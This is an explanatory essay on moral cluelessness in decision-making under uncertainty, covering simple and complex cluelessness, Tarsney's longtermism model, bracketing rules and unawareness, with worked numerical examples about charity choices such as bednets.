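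The company can rely less on forecasts and people by making actions reversible. The agent can move a directory to a holding area on cheaper storage instead of deleting it, so that anyone who needs it can get it back. Nobody has to predict who that will be, but the company has to decide how long to keep the files. If it keeps them for five weeks, a monthly billing run that reads them will happen while they can still be restored, but a yearly audit may come too late.

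## Consequences too distant to estimate

A company that keeps deleted files for five weeks has decided which effects it cares about and roughly when they would appear, but moral philosophers usually set no time limit on the effects that count. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and most other moral theories give consequences some weight. On the usual view, a harm matters just as much if it comes in a thousand years. Nobody can forecast that far, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

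### How a small act changes the distant future

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) describes someone who stops on the way home to help an old woman across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys, and they delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilizes the egg, and so which child is born. Everything that child and its descendants do is then an effect of the help. These effects almost certainly matter more, for better or worse, than one safe crossing.

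Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, argued that consequentialism can't guide anyone. Many important acts change who will exist, and many trivial acts do so indirectly. Nobody can trace the vast effects that follow, and the foreseeable ones are "a drop in the ocean", as MIT's *Notes on Lenman* put it. If an act's rightness depends on all its effects, we have almost no idea which acts are right.

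Greaves disputes the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's 1973 comparison of an act's effects to ripples dying away on a pond, because the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation. The good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out, because a long series of random gains and losses rarely ends near zero. Suppose an act gains 1 now and has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to gain or lose 1. The later effects add up to a net gain or loss averaging about 80 in size, so the act turns out better than doing nothing in only 50.4% of cases.

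### When the unknown effects are symmetric

Greaves accepts all this but denies that it prevents anyone from choosing well, because a choice depends on expected values. Suppose an act gains 1 now and will later either gain or lose 1,000. If the chance of the later gain is exactly 0.5, the expected value is

1 + 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 1

The first gain of 1 hardly affects the final result, which will be 1,001 or −999, but it is still the only reason to prefer one choice to the other.

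Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness. For every story in which helping the old woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which refusing to help her does. The two stories should therefore get the same probability.

Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can contradict itself. Suppose someone is about to take a book from an unfamiliar shelf. The book is either red or not, so the principle seems to give a probability of 1/2 that it is red. But if we list ten possible colors, the probability becomes 1/10.

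Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. Medical researchers assume something similar when they analyze a trial from a neutral starting point, and it would be absurd to give the story about helping a probability of 0.9 and its mirror image 0.1. She concedes that nobody knows how to state the right restrictions in general. Her defense still seems strong in the old woman's case, because the two dictator stories differ only in which act they start with.

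Other replies to Lenman don't depend on perfect symmetry. *Clues for Consequentialists* (Burch-Brown, 2014) argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people have reason to follow them. An online essay that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that his conclusion wouldn't follow even if we were clueless, because what matters morally doesn't depend on whether we can reliably track it.

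### When there are reasons on both sides

In complex cluelessness, there are reasons to expect an act's distant effects to be better than the alternative's, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators recommend it mainly because the nets prevent the deaths of young children. But saving children also changes population size, through their own descendants and through how many children other parents have. There are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be harmful and that it would be beneficial. Foreign funding might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves.

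These arguments are not mirror images of one another, so nothing justifies a probability of exactly 0.5. Suppose all we can say about the earlier act is that the chance *p* of the later gain lies between 0.499 and 0.501. Its expected value is

1 + 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 2,000p − 999

which lies between −1 and 3. A natural rule for a set of models is that one act is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them. Acting is better than doing nothing if *p* is above 0.4995 and worse if it is below, so the rule gives no verdict. (Maxmin, which goes by the worst model, would reject the act.)

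This is different from a tie, where any small improvement would settle the choice. If the immediate gain rises from 1 to 1.5, the range becomes −0.5 to 3.5, which still includes both losses and gains, so the choice remains unsettled. Only an immediate gain above 2 would settle it. Philosophers call such acts incomparable.

The doubt about *p* is tiny, but its effect on the expected value grows in proportion to the later gain or loss. If that gain or loss were 100 instead of 1,000, the expected value would range from 0.8 to 1.2, and acting would clearly be better. If it were a million, the same doubt would move the expected value by 2,000 in either direction.

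*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the simple cases a problem too. If Greaves is right about the simple cases, the remaining question is what to do about the complex ones.

### Settling on one probability

Orthodox Bayesians say that a rational person should have a single probability for everything, however little evidence there is. Two people with the same evidence might settle on 0.5002 and 0.4992. The first would value the act at 1.4 and should do it, while the second would value it at −0.6 and refuse.

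Greaves thinks this answer may be correct. People have to choose anyway, and a best guess at least lets them choose consistently. But their choices then depend on a difference of a tenth of a percentage point that they cannot defend. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues argue in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025) that such precision is arbitrary and misrepresents what the evidence supports.

### How fast would effects have to fade?

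Distant effects might matter less because something else is likely to erase them first. Tarsney (2022) models this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* to test longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on the far future. The model compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programs would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, which counts as one unit. Work on risks to human survival would slightly raise the chance that civilization still exists in a thousand years.

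That second benefit lasts until a "nullifying event", after which it no longer matters whether civilization survived the first thousand years. The event might be a later catastrophe that destroys civilization anyway, or the rise of a new civilization after ours has died out. If such events happen at a rate of *r* per year, the chance that the benefit still matters after *t* years is e^(−rt). If humanity stays on Earth, the expected value of the grant is roughly

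(change in the chance of survival) × (value per year) / r

Tarsney deliberately uses pessimistic figures. He assumes that a thousand years of work by all of humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He values civilization on Earth at 600,000 units a year. If humanity also settles other stars, the value grows roughly with the cube of time.

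| Nullifying events per year | Value if humanity stays on Earth | Value if it settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 47 million |

The grant beats public health when its value is above 1. With settlement, this requires fewer than 0.000135 nullifying events a year, or about one every 7,400 years. On Earth alone, it requires fewer than 0.000000012 a year, or about one every 83 million years. The limit on Earth rises to 0.006 a year if the grant does 5,000 times as much for survival and if civilization on Earth is also worth 100 times as much a year.

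Nobody knows the rate, and averaging over the possible rates favors the grant. Even a one-in-a-million chance of the value in the table's bottom right cell has an expected value of 47 units. Tarsney notes that the case for longtermism may then rest on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, which many people consider a poor basis for a decision.

Fading can help with cluelessness. In the earlier example, if something will probably wipe out the later gain or loss before it happens, the expected value stays above zero and acting is better. But Tarsney assumes precise probabilities and sets aside harmful side effects of the grant. Suppose the grant might change the chance of survival by anything from −1 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. With settlement and one nullifying event every 100,000 years, its value lies anywhere from −16,600 to 33,200. When effects fade slowly, the far future matters more, so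 a small doubt about whether an effect is good or bad becomes a bigger problem.

### Setting aside what we can't judge

Many people would say a donor should ignore effects she can't judge. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this into a precise rule, which they call bracketing. They illustrate it with invented numbers and a case from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in which a donor chooses between bednets and a charity that grants wishes to critically ill children.

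| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future people, if resources run out | Future people, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

The chance that resources run out is 30% if she pays for the wish, and anywhere from 30% to 80% if she pays for bednets. The expected value is then 6 for the wish and between −60 and 15 for bednets, so the comparison doesn't settle which is better. But the uncertainty is only about effects on future people. If she leaves those effects out, bednets are better by 10 to 1.

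The simplest version, bottom-up bracketing, sets aside each person for whom it is unclear which option is better and adds up the effects on everyone else. This can give very bad results. Suppose a switch is either up or down, and nobody has any idea how likely each position is.

| Option | Switch up | Switch down |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann gets 1, Ben gets 10 | Ann gets 1, Cara gets 10 |
| Second | Cara gets 20 | Ben gets 20 |

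The second option provides 20 in total and the first provides 11, whichever way the switch is set. But it is unclear which option is better for Ben or for Cara, so the rule counts only the effect on Ann and recommends the first option.

Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which bases the choice on the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. In this case the group is all three people, so the second option is better under this rule. In the donation case, the largest such group is the two children, so bednets are still the better choice.

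*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, by the pseudonymous essayist Impartial Partially (2026), defends the simpler rule by arguing that reasons to help come from individual people. Ann has a complaint against the second option, and neither Ben nor Cara has a clear complaint against the first. Mogensen replies that this depends on how we identify people. If we give a name to whoever would get 20 under the second option, that person certainly loses under the first.

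Both versions can also rank options in a circle:

| Option | Switch up | Switch down |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ann 2, Ben 2 | Ann 2, Ben 10 |
| B | Ann 1, Ben 20 | Ann 1, Ben 2 |
| C | Ann 0, Ben 10 | Ann 0, Ben 20 |

A beats B and B beats C, because only Ann's result is clear in those comparisons. But C beats A, because its total is clearly higher. Someone who follows these rankings one step at a time may give up A for a slightly worse version of A. Kollin and colleagues prevent this by first ruling out any plan that involves a clearly worse choice in total, then bracketing only among the plans that remain. They admit that this rule may fail to recommend gathering useful information.

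The larger doubt is whether bracketing gives the advice people want from it. Kollin and colleagues argue that it favors helping people soon over trying to shape the far future. In the online discussion of *Bracketing Cluelessness*, one reader objected that many longtermists think AI may soon kill the people who receive bednets, so a donor can't assume that such risks concern only the distant future. DiGiovanni, a coauthor of the paper, also has doubts, because bednets seem good for some far-future people and bad for others. If the effect on each person is clear but the overall balance isn't, setting aside the unclear effects won't settle the choice.

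### Accepting that some acts can't be ranked

Mogensen accepts that the donor can't say which charity does more good. This may be the most honest description of her evidence, but it doesn't tell her what she may do. Greaves compares three possibilities. A permissive rule excludes an option only if another option beats it under every probability assignment, so the donor may choose either charity. A strict rule excludes an option if another beats it under even one probability assignment, so she may choose neither. The third possibility is that there is no definite answer about whether either choice is permissible.

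Greaves thinks the third rule best explains why these choices feel so uncomfortable. A donkey between two equally good piles of hay can pick one at random without worrying, and the permissive rule makes the donor's position look much the same. But explaining the discomfort doesn't justify it, and the third rule doesn't help the donor choose any more than the permissive rule does.

Other moral considerations might help. In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, DiGiovanni (2025) proposes applying bracketing to moral views instead of people. If one view can't rank two acts, the donor sets it aside and follows the views that can. For example, a donor who can't rank two acts by their total consequences might choose between them based on a duty to help people in urgent need. The donor would still have no better estimate of which act does more good.

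### Effects that nobody has thought of

The ranges so far cover only effects that someone has listed. DiGiovanni argues that unawareness, our failure to think of every possible effect, makes the problem much worse. He says we are justified in preferring one act for its consequences only if we can expect our ideal selves to prefer it too, and he concludes that we are never justified in such a preference. The effects we have yet to discover might favor either act, and Kollin and colleagues say that a catch-all for them calls for a wide set of probabilities. A range of 0.499 to 0.501 would then be far too narrow.

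Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that reasonable doubt isn't that wide. For example, they think no reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce risks from AI saves only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident, because attempts to prevent catastrophes can backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone make a weapon.

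The Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can, held a competition in August 2026 for replies to DiGiovanni. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it drew 76 essays but did not significantly change the judges' minds. The judges were Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, who have all written about cluelessness as a serious problem, so their verdict is weak evidence of how strong the replies are.

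The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that we can still prefer some acts to others even if we require all the probabilities to agree. Suppose one model gives acts X, Y and Z values of 10, 0 and 4, and another gives them 0, 10 and 4. Tossing a coin between X and Y is worth 5 under both models, so it is better than Z. We can therefore rule out Z and choose an act that is best under at least one model. Clifton replied that being best under one model is weak support for an act, since it may look terrible under another. His example is staying at a relatively responsible AI laboratory instead of leaving to campaign for a pause. He also doubts that we can tell in practice which acts are like Z.

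Magnus Vinding objected that a single dissenting probability shouldn't turn a clear verdict into none. He suggested measuring how strongly the evidence favors an act, for example by

score = (difference between the midpoints) / (sum of the half-widths)

where each act has a range of expected values. A score above 1 means that the ranges don't overlap. The act with a range of −1 to 3 scores 1/2 against doing nothing, so the evidence favors it moderately.

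Clifton mainly worries that nobody can say where the ranges end. In the donation case, bednets score −0.76 against the wish, so the formula favors the wish. But if the highest chance that resources run out is 40% instead of 80%, the range for bednets becomes 0 to 15 and the score becomes 0.2, which favors bednets. A graded score avoids suddenly losing a verdict, but it still depends on a limit that the donor can't justify.

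### Which decisions are affected

Complex cluelessness also affects decisions outside charity. Greaves notes that a government deciding whether to go to war or raise taxes has serious reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. The same is true of a person deciding which job to take, whether to have children or even whether to give up caffeine. Most people make such choices somewhat arbitrarily and aren't greatly troubled by it. Greaves suggests that either donors worry too much, or their discomfort comes from something other than cluelessness.

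The argument doesn't apply to choices whose unknown effects are symmetric, such as whether to help someone across the road. It is also weaker when the chooser's aims are limited. A person who gives up caffeine to sleep better this month can judge the result by her sleep, even if the change also affects who will exist in a thousand years. Some comparisons are still hard with limited aims, and a parent who cares only about her family may be unable to compare two jobs. But the stakes are smaller, so the reasons she can assess are more likely to outweigh the ones she can't.

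Treating a child for malaria raises the same questions about population as donating bednets. If those questions made the donation doubtful, they would make the treatment equally doubtful when judged by its total consequences. But the doctor also has a duty to her patient, which settles what she should do, while a donor who only wants to do the most good has no such duty.
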